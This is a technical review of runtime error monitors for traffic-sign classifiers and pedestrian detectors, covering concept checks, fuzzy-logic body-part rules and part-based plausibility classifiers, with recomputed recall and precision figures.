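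The table of labels and concepts gives a partial estimate of how well the stricter check would perform. It would raise an alarm in all 57 cases where the label was right despite a wrong concept, because if the concepts had matched another real sign, the model would have output that sign's label. These would be the only needless alarms, about 0.5% of the right labels. Of the 285 wrong labels, the check would catch all except the coherent errors. The paper does not report how many of these there were, although anyone with the model and the test images could count them in minutes. If there were 50, the check's recall would be 82%; if there were 200, it would be 30%. The model would leave fewer uncaught errors than the average plain network only if it made at most about 118 coherent errors.

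### Detection rates from related checks

Earlier experiments on the benchmark allow monitor recall and precision to be calculated for models in which the label does not depend on the concepts alone. Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020), in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*, accept a label only if the recognised concepts support that sign and no other. For example, they reject the label "speed limit 80" if the digit 8 is missing from the concepts. They compared several ways of connecting labels and concepts inside one network. The following table gives monitor recall and precision, calculated from the accuracies and rejection rates they report.

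| How the network computes label and concepts | Accuracy without check | Labels rejected | Accuracy of accepted labels | Monitor recall | Monitor precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each from the image, independently | 92.34% | 15.05% | 98.14% | 79% | 40% |
| Concepts depend on the label | 92.03% | 10.15% | 95.29% | 47% | 37% |
| Label depends on the concepts | 98.04% | 11.72% | 99.35% | 71% | 12% |

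The first two networks are about equally accurate, but the check catches 79% of the first network's errors and only 47% of the second's. This is partly because the check rejects more labels in the first network. Another reason is that concepts computed with the help of the label tend to agree with it even when it is wrong, which produces coherent errors. In the third network, which is most like a bottleneck model, the check catches 71% of the errors but also rejects about a tenth of correct labels, and seven out of eight alarms are false. Synthetic signs made up about 39% of the dataset, so the rates could differ on photographs alone.

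In *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability*, Karimi, Heidarshenas and Edmonson (2022) had one network output the label and the concepts side by side, rather than deriving the label from the concepts, so that the two could contradict each other. The system raised an alarm whenever the predicted concepts differed from those of the predicted sign.

They tested the check on images slightly altered to mislead the network. With the strongest alterations, the network got 88 of every 100 images wrong, and the check caught 72 of these errors (81.8%). Across three strengths of alteration, it caught an average of 62.2% of errors. Comparing the labels of two ordinary networks caught 77 of the 88 errors made with the strongest alterations, and combining the two methods caught 86.

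These recall figures are weak evidence about performance in ordinary driving. Karimi and colleagues do not count false alarms, and at an error rate of 88%, a constant alarm would catch every error with a precision of 88%. The gain from the combination is more informative because it shows that the second network exposed errors in which the first network's concepts and label agreed. The combination also needs about twice the computation.

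Brunner and colleagues instead read the concepts from a trained classifier with a probe, a linear map from its last hidden layer to 49 values. They also tested a graded version of their check, which measures the angle between these values and the pattern of the labelled sign. Its ROC curve was close to that of Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 100 times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Their check needs only one run. The classifier was 99.27% accurate, which left only about a hundred errors to detect, too few to separate methods with similar curves. They give no detection rate for the yes-or-no version.

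The graded version could help with cases like the missed roadwork sign because it preserves differences between scores below the cut. A cut at 0.5 turns "construction site" scores of 0.49 and 0.01 both into 0. A monitor that uses the uncut scores could raise an alarm at 0.49, because the model nearly detected the symbol. Costa de Araujo and colleagues do not report the uncut score for their example, so it is unclear whether this would have worked there.

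### Moving the patterns further apart

Brunner and colleagues describe the list of valid patterns as an error-detecting code, which computers use to detect flipped bits in stored or transmitted data. If any two valid patterns differ in at least d positions, up to d − 1 wrong values cannot turn one valid pattern into another, so the check detects them. With d = 1, even a single wrong value may go undetected.

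In the 43-concept scheme, d is 1. In 2024, Heidemann and colleagues measured the distances between all triangular signs and found the yield sign one concept away from most of the others. If the model misses the symbol on one of these warning signs, the remaining concepts match the yield sign. The team replaced "triangular" with separate concepts for triangles that point up and triangles that point down, as the yield sign does. This raised the distance from 1 to 3. If the model then missed the symbol on a roadwork sign, it would report a blank upward triangle, which matches no sign in the set, so the stricter check would raise an alarm.

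To test the effect, the researchers randomly flipped up to 5% of the true concept values. Accuracy on the yield sign fell much less with the two triangle concepts than with one. The repair needs only one more concept and no new images.

Other pairs of signs remain close. "Pedestrians" and "children crossing" still differ in only one concept, which Heidemann and colleagues consider unlikely to matter for safety. The speed limits look more troublesome. The scheme records which digits appear on a sign but not their order, so a 120 km/h sign has the digits 0, 1 and 2, and a 20 km/h sign has 0 and 2. If the model misses the 1 on a 120 km/h sign, the remaining concepts are a valid description of a 20 km/h sign. Concepts for two-digit and three-digit numbers would separate this pair.

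The choice of concepts also matters when engineers want a short list. If a concept appears on n of N signs, it can expose 2n(N − n) of the N(N − 1) possible confusions between two signs. Karimi and colleagues ranked concepts by this share, with a deduction for overlap, and found that the top five ("circle", "triangle", "black", "number 0" and "red") detected almost as many errors in the combined scheme as all twelve of their concepts. They considered only concepts shared by at least two signs, since a symbol that appears on a single sign can expose only 2 in 43 confusions (under 5%). By this measure "construction site" has little value, yet in the original 43-concept scheme it is the only difference between a roadwork sign and a yield sign. A ranking for safety would have to weight each confusion by its consequences.

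Larger distances protect against a few independent concept errors. They don't protect against errors like the ice warning read as "keep right", in which seven wrong concepts together formed a valid sign. All 43 scores came from one network and one poor image, and whatever made the network respond as if to a blue disc apparently affected colour, shape and symbol together. To catch such an error, a monitor needs information from outside the concept layer, for example from an independent network, a map or the previous video frames.

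Rules about concepts can also improve the classifier before deployment. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) attach probes to a trained network and state rules such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". They then search for the smallest change to an image that breaks a rule. One such change leaves the label "stop sign" in place but stops the probe from detecting an octagon, which a test of labels alone would miss. Retraining on these images made networks about as robust as the usual method does and reduced their reliance on misleading features more. The experiments evaluated the retrained networks but did not test a monitor's alarms.

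### Why pedestrians are harder

Costa de Araujo and colleagues doubt that their method carries over easily to tasks such as pedestrian detection. They call traffic signs a simplified case in which the concepts are straightforward to define, whereas the features of a pedestrian are subtle. They say engineers need a systematic way to define and annotate concepts before the method can be applied to such tasks. Brunner and colleagues had the same difficulty defining concepts for much simpler images. They chose traffic signs partly because they saw no sensible list of attributes for handwritten digits or for the everyday objects in CIFAR-10.

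The rules also depend on every roadwork sign having the same four concepts, so that a missing one always points to an error or a poor view. The visible parts of a pedestrian vary. A pedestrian behind a parked car may show only a head and one arm, and one in a long coat may show no legs. Exact patterns would reject many correct detections of pedestrians, and rules loose enough to accept all of these people would let more errors through.

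## A rule that body parts belong to a person, applied to pedestrian detectors

The visible parts of a pedestrian vary, but a weaker rule is possible that doesn't require any particular part to be visible: wherever there is an arm or a leg, there should be a person. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Concept Embeddings for Fuzzy Logic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, used this rule to build a runtime monitor for missed people. They tested it on the detectors Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, with images from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs.

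### Body-part probes on an unchanged detector

The researchers left both trained detectors unchanged and attached five concept probes to each, for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. A detector layer produces a grid of activations, with a list of numbers for each position in the image. Each probe scores every position with the same weights, producing a coarse map of where its body part appears. The program then enlarges this map to the size of the image.

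The researchers trained the probes on maps of the true body parts, which they made from COCO's skeleton annotations. They drew an eye, wrist or ankle as a filled circle, and a leg as a line from hip to knee to ankle. The width of the circles and lines was 5% of the person's height. They treated joints as absent if annotators had marked them as hidden. Schwalbe had adapted this kind of probe to large object detectors a year earlier, in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations Using Concept Embeddings* (2021).

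The method can reveal a missed person because a detector's inner layers may contain evidence that never reaches the output. *TRIM* (2026), a study of laser-based detectors, points out that a miss may not leave even a low-confidence candidate, but the probes read the activations directly. If they respond strongly to a leg where the detector has drawn no box, the output is inconsistent with the inner layers.

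### The rule for a single pixel

The rule for each pixel is "if this pixel belongs to a body part, it belongs to a person". The program computes a value B for "body part" by combining the five probe scores with "or". The value P for "person" is the detector's confidence score for the person box that contains the pixel, or 0 if no box does.

Ordinary logic would need a yes or no for both. Fuzzy logic keeps the uncut scores as truth values between 0 and 1 and replaces the logical operations with arithmetic. Product logic, one of the versions the researchers tested, uses these formulas:

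- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = a·b
- a or b = a + b − a·b
- a implies b = (not a) or b = 1 − a + a·b

For example, a pixel might lie on the shin of a person the detector has nearly missed, with only a weak candidate box there (P = 0.1). If the leg probe gives 0.8, the ankle probe 0.5 and the others 0, then B = 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9. The truth value of the rule is 1 − 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.19, and the alarm value is its negation, 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. With a confident box of P = 0.95, the alarm value would be 0.045.

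The alarm value is B·(1 − P), so when B is close to 0, the alarm value is too, whatever the detector has reported. If the detector misses a person and the probes don't respond to that person's arms and legs, the monitor therefore raises no alarm and counts the rule as fulfilled. The probes and the detector's boxes depend on the same network, so one weakness can affect both. The monitor also has no probe for the torso, so it can locate only parts of a missed person.

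An if-then rule raises no alarm when its condition is not met. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, regard this as an advantage because it avoids alarms about irrelevant scenes. For detecting missed pedestrians, however, it is the main gap in the method.

Product logic also allows "implies" to be calculated as P/B, capped at 1. On a nearly empty pixel with B = 0.02 and P = 0.001, this gives the rule a truth value of 0.05 and so an alarm value of 0.95, while the formula above gives an alarm value of 0.02. The researchers dropped the division because it produced many needless alarms in preliminary tests.

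### From pixels to an alarm for the image

The monitor averages the alarm values over every window of 33 × 33 pixels, about the height of a head in the test data, and takes the highest average as the image's suspicion score, because a single odd pixel should not stop a car. Each alarm has a location, so a vehicle could ignore alarms far from its path. In the dissertation *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Schwalbe suggests that an alarm could also start an alternative computation or lower the confidence that later components place in the detection.

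The researchers used the same window to define an error. An image counts as faulty if at least half the pixels in some window lie inside a true person's box but outside the predicted ones. This definition includes people the detector found but enclosed in too small a box, and it excludes many small, distant people. Someone 40 pixels tall and 13 wide fills at most 429 of a window's 1,089 pixels, so the detector can miss that person entirely without the image counting as faulty.

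The share of images counted as faulty depends heavily on the window size. It is 27.7% with the 33-pixel window, 49.1% with a 17-pixel window, and 95.0% with a single pixel. *LFA* (2026), a later monitor for camera-based detectors, uses no window and marks an image as faulty if any object lacks a sufficiently overlapping box of the right class. Precision figures from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

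The window also makes the default alarm threshold of 0.5 hard to reach. For a person 200 pixels tall, one leg in the training maps is a strip 10 pixels wide, which fills about 30% of a window. Even a perfect probe response to that one leg would average only about 0.3. This may be why the best thresholds in the experiments were far from 0.5.

### Calibrating the probes

The product B·(1 − P) makes sense only if a score of 0.8 means about the same from a probe as from the detector. A score is calibrated if it matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the pixels with a leg score of 0.8 belong to a leg. The largest gap between score and frequency, averaged over the five Mask R-CNN probes, was 0.146 when the probes were trained with cross-entropy, a standard training objective. It was 0.621 with Dice loss, which researchers often choose for small regions because it offsets the large number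 of background pixels.

They then applied the Laplace approximation, a correction that treats the trained weights as the centre of a range of plausible weights and uses the whole range to compute each score. This makes overconfident scores less extreme and needs no change to the detector. The correction reduced the gap from 0.621 to 0.451 for Dice loss, but only from 0.146 to 0.140 for cross-entropy. The researchers used cross-entropy from then on.

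Calibration had little effect on the alarms. With product logic, it raised the image-level AUROC from 0.689 to 0.696 for EfficientDet and left it at 0.632 for Mask R-CNN.

### Accuracy of the probes and the alarms

The usual measure for such maps is intersection over union, the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region divided by the number in either. A perfect map scores 1. The table gives this score at a threshold of 0.5 and, in brackets, at the best threshold for each probe.

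| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.42 (0.44) | 0.30 (0.34) |
| Leg | 0.26 (0.33) | 0.25 (0.31) |
| Arm | 0.25 (0.33) | 0.24 (0.31) |
| Ankle | 0.13 (0.21) | 0.06 (0.14) |
| Wrist | 0.12 (0.18) | 0.07 (0.15) |

These values are low, but small shifts in position greatly reduce the overlap for thin shapes. A predicted strip that has the right width but lies half a width to one side has an overlap of only 0.33 with the true strip. A bigger problem is that the researchers tested each probe only on images that contain its body part, so the overlaps don't measure how often the leg probe responds to a fence post on an empty street.

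The alarm values had an AUROC of about 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.85 for EfficientDet at the pixel level, but only about 0.63 and 0.70 at the image level. The pixel-level figures are probably higher partly because every photograph contains many pixels, such as sky and wall, that are easy to rank as harmless. An image's score depends on the window with the highest alarm value, so one false response to a table leg can rank an image without errors above one that has them.

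The test set may also lack scenes without people, where a vehicle would most need the monitor not to raise false alarms. The set has 2,693 photographs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports exactly the same number of COCO validation images that contain a person. If the two sets are the same, none of the results cover false alarms on scenes without people.

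### Comparison with a constant alarm

Schwalbe and colleagues report much of the image-level performance as F-scores, which combine precision and recall in one number:

F_β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is the F1 score. Recall counts far more than precision with β = 10, and far less with β = 0.1. A constant alarm has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its score is (1 + β²)·b / (β²·b + 1).

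Calculating that score requires the base rate for each detector, but the paper's appendix lists only one figure, 27.7%. This figure fits Mask R-CNN, because a constant alarm at that base rate has an F10 of 0.975, the value the researchers report for all six versions of the Mask R-CNN monitor.

The 27.7% share of faulty images can't be right for EfficientDet. Its monitor reportedly reaches a recall of at least 98% with a precision of at least 60%. If only 27.7% of the images were faulty, it would have to reject at most about a quarter of the faultless images, which would imply an AUROC of at least 0.73. The highest reported AUROC is 0.70. If the monitor's best F10 of 0.993 is again the score of a constant alarm, about 58% of the images are faulty for EfficientDet. This figure is an inference, and rounding alone allows anything from 57% to 60%.

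The table compares the monitor, in its calibrated product-logic version, with a constant alarm at these base rates.

| | Mask R-CNN monitor | Constant alarm, b = 27.7% | EfficientDet monitor | Constant alarm, b ≈ 58% (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.632 | 0.5 | 0.696 | 0.5 |
| Best F10 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.993 | 0.993 (basis of the inference) |
| Best F1 | 0.465 | 0.434 | 0.753 | about 0.74 |
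| Best F0.1 | 0.470 | 0.279 | 0.896 | about 0.59 |
| F1 at threshold 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.434 | 0.523 | about 0.74 |

The high F10 of 0.993 is not evidence that the monitor works. The F1 scores are only slightly better than those of the constant alarm, even though the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the test images. At the default threshold, the monitor scores well below the constant alarm for both detectors. The clear gain is in F0.1, which mainly measures the share of alarms that are correct.

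Schwalbe and colleagues highlight two settings of the monitor for EfficientDet. If 584 of 1,000 images are faulty, the first setting, with a recall of 98% and a precision of 60%, catches about 572 of them but also raises false alarms on about 381 of the 416 faultless images. The second, with a recall of 10% and a precision of 95%, catches 58 faulty images and misses 526, with three false alarms. The researchers conclude that their simple rule recovered most of EfficientDet's errors. That is true of the first setting, but a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would catch all of them. The second setting is more useful, provided that other safety measures deal with the remaining errors.

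Fuzzy logic helped less than the paper's title might suggest. With a threshold of 0.5, calibrated product logic had an F1 of 0.243 for Mask R-CNN, against 0.146 for yes-or-no logic, which first rounds every score to yes or no. With a tuned threshold, the two were almost equal (0.465 and 0.455). The fuzzy versions still had a higher F0.1 for Mask R-CNN, at best 0.492 against 0.421 for yes-or-no logic. For EfficientDet there was practically no difference.

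The monitor's higher AUROC for EfficientDet does not prove the rule suits this detector better, because the researchers used 400 × 400 pixel images for Mask R-CNN and 640 × 640 pixel images for EfficientDet. A 33-pixel window therefore covers a smaller part of the scene for EfficientDet, and smaller people count as errors.

### The reverse rule for false detections

The same probes can test the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part. The monitor checks whether the probes respond anywhere inside each predicted person box. The researchers counted a box as a false positive of the detector if its score was above 0.5 and true person boxes covered less than 20% of it. These false positives were rare, at 1.60% of predictions for Mask R-CNN and 0.03% for EfficientDet.

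Here the monitor easily beat a constant alarm, with a best F1 for Mask R-CNN of 0.25 against 0.03. Its AUROC for that detector was 0.93. For EfficientDet the AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 depending on the logic, perhaps because there were so few ghosts to rank. Results were poor for very small boxes and better for larger ones.

Even so, most of these alarms are wrong. The reported F1 and F0.1 scores for Mask R-CNN imply that, at the threshold with the best F1, at most about one alarm in six marks a ghost. A vehicle that ignored every detection with an alarm would discard at least about five others for each ghost it removed, and many of those would be real people. The researchers see the rule as useful mainly for selecting images for people to inspect. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) later used a separate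 part-based classifier to check reported objects.

### What inspection of the alarms revealed

Schwalbe and colleagues also looked through the images that violated the original rule most strongly. Mask R-CNN tended to draw too small a box when an obstacle, or the person's own body, divided the visible figure into pieces. It also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, for example by the edge of the picture. An engineer can act on such findings by adding training images in which obstacles divide the visible figure in the same way. Precision matters less for this purpose, since a false alarm takes a few seconds of someone's attention.

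The researchers also propose averaging the rule's truth value over a whole test set to compare detectors. With calibrated product logic, Mask R-CNN scored 0.991 and EfficientDet 0.977. Both values are close to 1 because most pixels show no body part and so fulfil the rule automatically. The distance from 1 is more informative, and it is about two and a half times as large for EfficientDet as for Mask R-CNN.

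### Later work on rules and missed people

The University of Lübeck project *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints* continues the approach with the rule that a head implies a person. Other recent studies are relevant to weaknesses of the 2022 monitor, but none repeats the body-part experiment.

One weakness of product logic is that it treats body parts as independent when it computes "or". Its formula, a + b − a·b, gives the probability that at least one of two events occurs if the events are independent, but wrists and arms are not. If both probes give 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 for "some body part". If the wrist probe merely responds to the same evidence as the arm probe, the value should stay at 0.5.

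Ascárate and colleagues measured how much the independence assumption reduces performance. An evaluator that treated the concepts as independent identified broken rules almost perfectly in computer-generated still images of coloured shapes, with an AUROC of 0.9995. Its AUROC fell to 0.750 in videos of colliding shapes, where one event depends on another. It was 0.821 on photographs and 0.490, no better than guessing, on videos of people and everyday objects.

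They replaced the fixed formulas with small trained networks, one for each logical operation. Ordinary images rarely break a sensible rule, so for training the researchers took the features for the two halves of a rule from different images, such as one with a body part and one without a person, and computed the correct answer from the labels. The AUROC rose to 0.833 for the colliding shapes, 0.899 for the photographs and 0.724 for the videos of people. Without the mixed pairs, it stayed at 0.5.

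The trained version is less transparent. A person can still see which rule failed, but can't recompute the alarm from a few named scores, as they could in the shin example. The experiments use scenes that really break a rule, such as a baby with no adult watching. The results may not carry over to cases where an adult is standing in plain view and the detector misses them.

Better logic cannot make up for poor concept scores. *COCOLogic-V2* (2026), a benchmark of logical rules about everyday photographs, includes rules that require counting objects. Models that received object counts directly did little better on these rules than other models, because the counts were too noisy. Poor concept scores probably limit the body-part rule in the same way, since the overlaps for wrists and ankles were so small.

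There is better evidence that reading the inner layers helps. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) compared two ways of finding a detector's wrong predictions, one that used only the outputs and box information and one that added internal features. The internal features improved the results in 15 of 16 conditions, on a measure corrected for the base rate of each error type, and did so without named concepts. The study covered only predictions the detector had made, so it does not show how much internal features help with people for whom there is no box.

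Zimmermann and colleagues also use no named concepts, and they address missed people directly. Their monitor compares the activations of a detector, YOLOv8, with those of DINO, a separate general-purpose image network, and rejects an image when the two representations point in different directions. On the COCO validation images, the detector found 64.3% of all people. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5%, at a threshold tuned for a false-positive rate of 5%. With three other monitors, based on statistics of the detector's own activations, it found at most 65.5%.

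The comparison somewhat favours the new monitor, because Zimmermann and colleagues trained it on examples of missed people, while the three others only learned what normal activations look like. A monitor can also raise this figure by rejecting crowded photographs, in which detectors miss many people. On six sets of unfamiliar images, including cartoons, paintings and photographs taken in bad weather, the detector found on average only 34.2% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted.

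## Checking detected pedestrians and cars by their visible parts

The body-part rule uses the detector's own activations, so a weakness in the detector can also cause errors in the monitor. Keser and colleagues instead built their monitor around a second, much smaller network. It receives only the image inside each box the detector reports and checks whether that image contains the parts of a person or a car. Patrick Feifel, by contrast, built body parts into the detector itself in a doctoral thesis at the University of Oldenburg.

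### From a reported box to an alarm

The monitor processes each reported box in four steps:

1. The program cuts the box out of the image and resizes the crop to a standard size.
2. A filter converts the crop to a single-channel edge image that depends little on colour and lighting.
3. A small concept bottleneck model scores ten parts in the edge image and computes a class from the scores. Five parts belong to people (head, arm, torso, leg, hand) and five to cars (wheel, window, headlight, door, licence plate).
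4. The program compares this class with the detector's and raises an alarm if they differ.

After an alarm on a "person" box, an engineer can look up which body parts got low scores. The method works with any detector that outputs labelled boxes, because it needs nothing from the detector's inner layers.

The filter addresses a known weakness of image networks. They rely heavily on texture and colour, so they perform poorly in unusual light or weather. The filter's formula comes from a physical theory of how materials reflect light. One trainable value sets the width of a blur, and a wider blur suppresses more noise but keeps less fine detail. Removing colour also stops the monitor from associating people with a particular skin colour.

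Keser and colleagues trained the small model on Broden, a collection of images with labelled object parts. Labelling parts is expensive, so they hoped to reuse Broden's labels for road scenes instead of labelling parts in every new dataset.

### Accuracy on clean and corrupted images

On clean test images from Broden, the filter slightly reduced accuracy. The model classified 87.4% of people and 90.3% of cars correctly with the filter, compared with 89.3% and 91.4% without it. Accuracy for the individual parts was between 90% and 95% with the filter. These part accuracies are hard to interpret because Keser and colleagues do not report how often each part appears. If few images show a licence plate, a model that always predicts "no licence plate" would still score highly.

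They then corrupted the test images with fog, frost, snow, blur, noise, compression and changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, at severity level three of five. Accuracy for people fell to between 33% and 35% without the filter but stayed between 65% and 86% with it. For cars, accuracy was 42% to 70% without the filter and 75% to 89% with it.

Without the filter, the figures for people are oddly uniform. A change in saturation harmed performance as much as snow did, which suggests that the plain model failed in the same way each time, perhaps by defaulting to one answer. The researchers did not compare the filter with a simpler remedy, adding corrupted images to the training data. The filter helped this model a great deal, but another plain model might have needed it less.

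With the filter, accuracy on people was lowest in snow and noise, probably because flakes and speckles add edges to the image. If an accuracy of 65% also held on the road, the monitor would contradict the detector on about one in three correctly detected pedestrians in snow.

### Alarms on two detectors

Keser and colleagues tested the monitor on two detectors, YOLOv5 on COCO images and SqueezeDet on KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car. They counted hallucinated objects, which are boxes that overlap no labelled object of their class. They also counted false positives, a broader category that also includes boxes whose intersection over union with a labelled object is below a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7.

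| Detector and images | Class | Errors counted | Monitor recall | Monitor precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | Person | Hallucinated objects | 4% | 20–23% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | Car | Hallucinated objects | 12% | 26–35% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | Person | All false positives | 4% | 31–40% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | Car | All false positives | 12–13% | 44–63% |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | Pedestrian | All false positives | 1% | 83% |
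| SqueezeDet, KITTI | Car | All false positives | 7% | 96% |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI, after tuning | Pedestrian | All false positives | 95% | 72% |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI, after tuning | Car | All false positives | 56% | 81% |

The ranges for YOLOv5 come from the two overlap thresholds. The monitor raised the same alarms at both thresholds, but its precision for all false positives is higher at the stricter one because more of the boxes count as wrong.

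Without tuning, the monitor rarely disagreed with the detector. On COCO, it caught roughly 120 of about 3,000 supposedly hallucinated people, and its precision of 20% implies about 480 false alarms. On KITTI, it raised only about 12 alarms for every 1,000 wrong pedestrian boxes.

One possible reason is that the small model may have to choose between person and car. The researchers describe only these two classes and do not explain what the model returns for a crop that shows neither. If it has to choose, a lamp post reported as a person will set off an alarm only if the model classifies it as a car.

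### Label errors behind the low recall

The researchers suspected labeling errors and inspected more than 50 of the supposed hallucinations that the monitor had not flagged. Most were due to missing, inaccurate or inconsistent labels in the dataset, even though the researchers also consulted a corrected version of the COCO labels. If the detector finds a real person whom the annotators overlooked, the evaluation counts the detection as a hallucination that the monitor missed, although both models were right.

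The true recall is therefore higher than 4%, but probably still low. If 90% of the roughly 2,880 uncaught hallucinations were label errors and all 120 caught ones were real, the monitor would have caught 120 of 408 real hallucinations, or 29%. Keser and colleagues suggest using the detector and monitor together to find mistakes in datasets. The inspection supports this use more than it supports the alarms, because a box that passes both models but matches no label is a good candidate for a missing label.

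### Tuning on the detector's own errors

Recall rose sharply when the researchers trained the monitor further on SqueezeDet's mistakes. They ran the detector on about 3,700 KITTI images, marked each reported box as a false positive or not, and tuned the bottleneck model on the cropped boxes. On the other half of the images, the monitor then caught 95% of the wrong pedestrian boxes and 56% of the wrong car boxes.

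These are the best results in the study, but Keser and colleagues do not report what share of SqueezeDet's boxes was wrong. If one pedestrian box in ten was wrong, a recall of 95% and a precision of 72% mean that the monitor rejected about 4% of the correct boxes. If half were wrong, it rejected about 37% of them. In summary, the researchers say that the monitor found over half of the errors with under 30% false alarms, meaning that under 30% of the alarms were needless.

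The random split of the images may also overstate the tuned monitor's performance, because KITTI's images come from recorded drives and the same pedestrian can appear in both halves. Splitting by drive would be a harder test.

Tuning also removes much of the monitor's independence from the detector, which was the reason for building it as a separate network. Keser and colleagues object to monitors designed for one detector because engineers must adapt them whenever the detector changes, which is costly and error-prone. The tuned monitor has the same drawback. An updated SqueezeDet might make different mistakes, so the 95% figure would not apply until someone had collected the new errors and tested the monitor on them. The untuned version avoids this work but caught only 1% of the wrong pedestrian boxes.

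It is also unclear whether people can still interpret the alarms after tuning. Keser and colleagues describe labels for whole boxes in the tuning data but none for parts, so each part score may no longer measure the part it is named after. They measured part accuracy on Broden before tuning but do not report it afterwards.

### Partly hidden objects and objects without a box

The untuned monitor had more trouble finding badly placed boxes than hallucinated objects. In COCO and KITTI, annotators usually draw the box around the visible part of an object. A crop showing half a person can therefore look the same whether the box is correct and the person is half hidden behind a car, or the box is misplaced and the person is in plain view. Annotators are also inconsistent about whether to draw one box or two when a tree divides a car into two visible pieces.

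Keser and colleagues suggest adding a small margin to each crop so that it would include part of the obstacle, but they have not tested this. The tuned results come from KITTI's "easy" category, which includes only large, fully visible objects, so they give little indication of how the monitor would perform when an obstacle cuts a box short.

For the same reason, a vehicle that deleted every box with an alarm would discard some detections of real people, as with the body-part probes. A pedestrian box with an overlap of 0.4, for example, counts as a false positive even though there is a real pedestrian in it.

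The monitor checks only reported boxes, so it cannot find objects the detector missed. The researchers leave missed objects to future work, along with testing whether the monitor runs fast enough. They expect it to be fast enough because the network is small and can process several boxes at once.

### Feifel's detector with built-in body parts

In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) examines how a detector's design can reduce functional insufficiencies. Feifel counts lack of interpretability as one, alongside lack of generalisation and lack of robustness. This stretches ISO's term, because a lack of interpretability makes a detector's errors harder to trace and repair but does not by itself make the detector dangerous.

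Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021) presented the first design in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*. It stores four learned lists of numbers, called prototypes, and detects a pedestrian where the image features are close enough to them. The researchers traced six written requirements to specific parts of the network and its code, a practice borrowed from the aviation software standard DO-178C. One required confidence scores to come from an interpretable process.

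The prototypes have no names, so an engineer can measure how close a pedestrian is to a prototype without knowing what the prototype represents. When Feifel later displayed the five pedestrians closest to each of the four prototypes, it was hard to tell what distinguished the groups.

The next design, which Feifel and the same co-authors introduced in *Leveraging Interpretability* (2021), uses named body parts. In the thesis these are head, torso, arm and leg. At each position of a coarse grid over the image, the network produces a list of numbers z. Each body part has a learned list c of the same length, its concept vector. The network computes the squared distance between the two,

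Δ = (z₁ − c₁)² + (z₂ − c₂)² + … + (z_D − c_D)²,

and converts it into a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ)), with γ = β·(m − Δ)/s + η.

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the distances, and the network learns β and η during training. A position counts as "arm" if p is above 0.5. For a positive β, this happens when Δ is below the critical distance m + η·s/β.

Two additional training goals make these distances meaningful. One pulls the features of labelled arm positions towards the arm vector, and the other pushes the features of background and other body parts away from it. This produces a map of body parts that a person can inspect, so the detector contains an interpretable intermediate representation.

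However, the boxes come from a parallel branch of the network, which predicts each pedestrian's centre and size from the same features z, not from this map. The body parts therefore do not explain why the detector reported a person, unlike the concepts in a concept bottleneck model.

### The rule that connects parts and boxes

The method combines the parts and boxes only in a final step, which discards any box that contains no body part. In *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* (2023), Feifel, Bonarens and Köster require the sum of part scores over all pixels in the box to be greater than zero. These scores must already be rounded to 0 or 1, since the probability p is never exactly zero.

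The rule is lenient because a single body-part pixel is enough to keep a box. A box 50 pixels high and 20 wide has 1,000 pixels, and the rule would keep it if one fence pixel inside it were mislabelled as "leg". The rule can only remove boxes, so it can't recover a missed pedestrian, and it may remove the box around a real pedestrian whose body parts the network fails to recognise.

Feifel's thesis measures how well the detectors find pedestrians and how well they separate body parts. It does not evaluate the check as a monitor, although the check resembles one. The thesis does not report monitor recall or precision, count the boxes the rule removed, or compare the same network with and without the rule. All tests use single images, and none tests an alarm during operation.

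### Which missed pedestrians count

For part of the evaluation, Feifel sorts pedestrians by how much they matter to a moving car. The scheme comes from *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022). The foreground extends to 24 metres, which Feifel gives as the distance for an emergency stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road. The background extends to 48 metres, the distance for a stop from 50 km/h. The values listed in the thesis actually yield 22 and 45 metres. A pedestrian counts as clearly visible unless obstacles or other people cover more of the bounding box than the pedestrian does.

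Feifel also separates badly placed boxes from ghosts, which are boxes with no clear relation to any pedestrian. A similar division would have helped Keser and colleagues, whose tuned results do not show how many caught errors were ghosts and how many were shifted boxes around real people.

The main measure is the log-average miss rate. It takes the share of pedestrians missed at nine confidence thresholds, chosen to allow between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image, and forms their geometric mean:

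exp((ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9).

In one version of the measure, Feifel counts only ghost detections as false positives and only undetected pedestrians who are clearly visible as misses. On real street images, the prototype design scored 0.16% in the foreground by this measure (lower is better), compared with 1.16% for a similar detector without prototypes.

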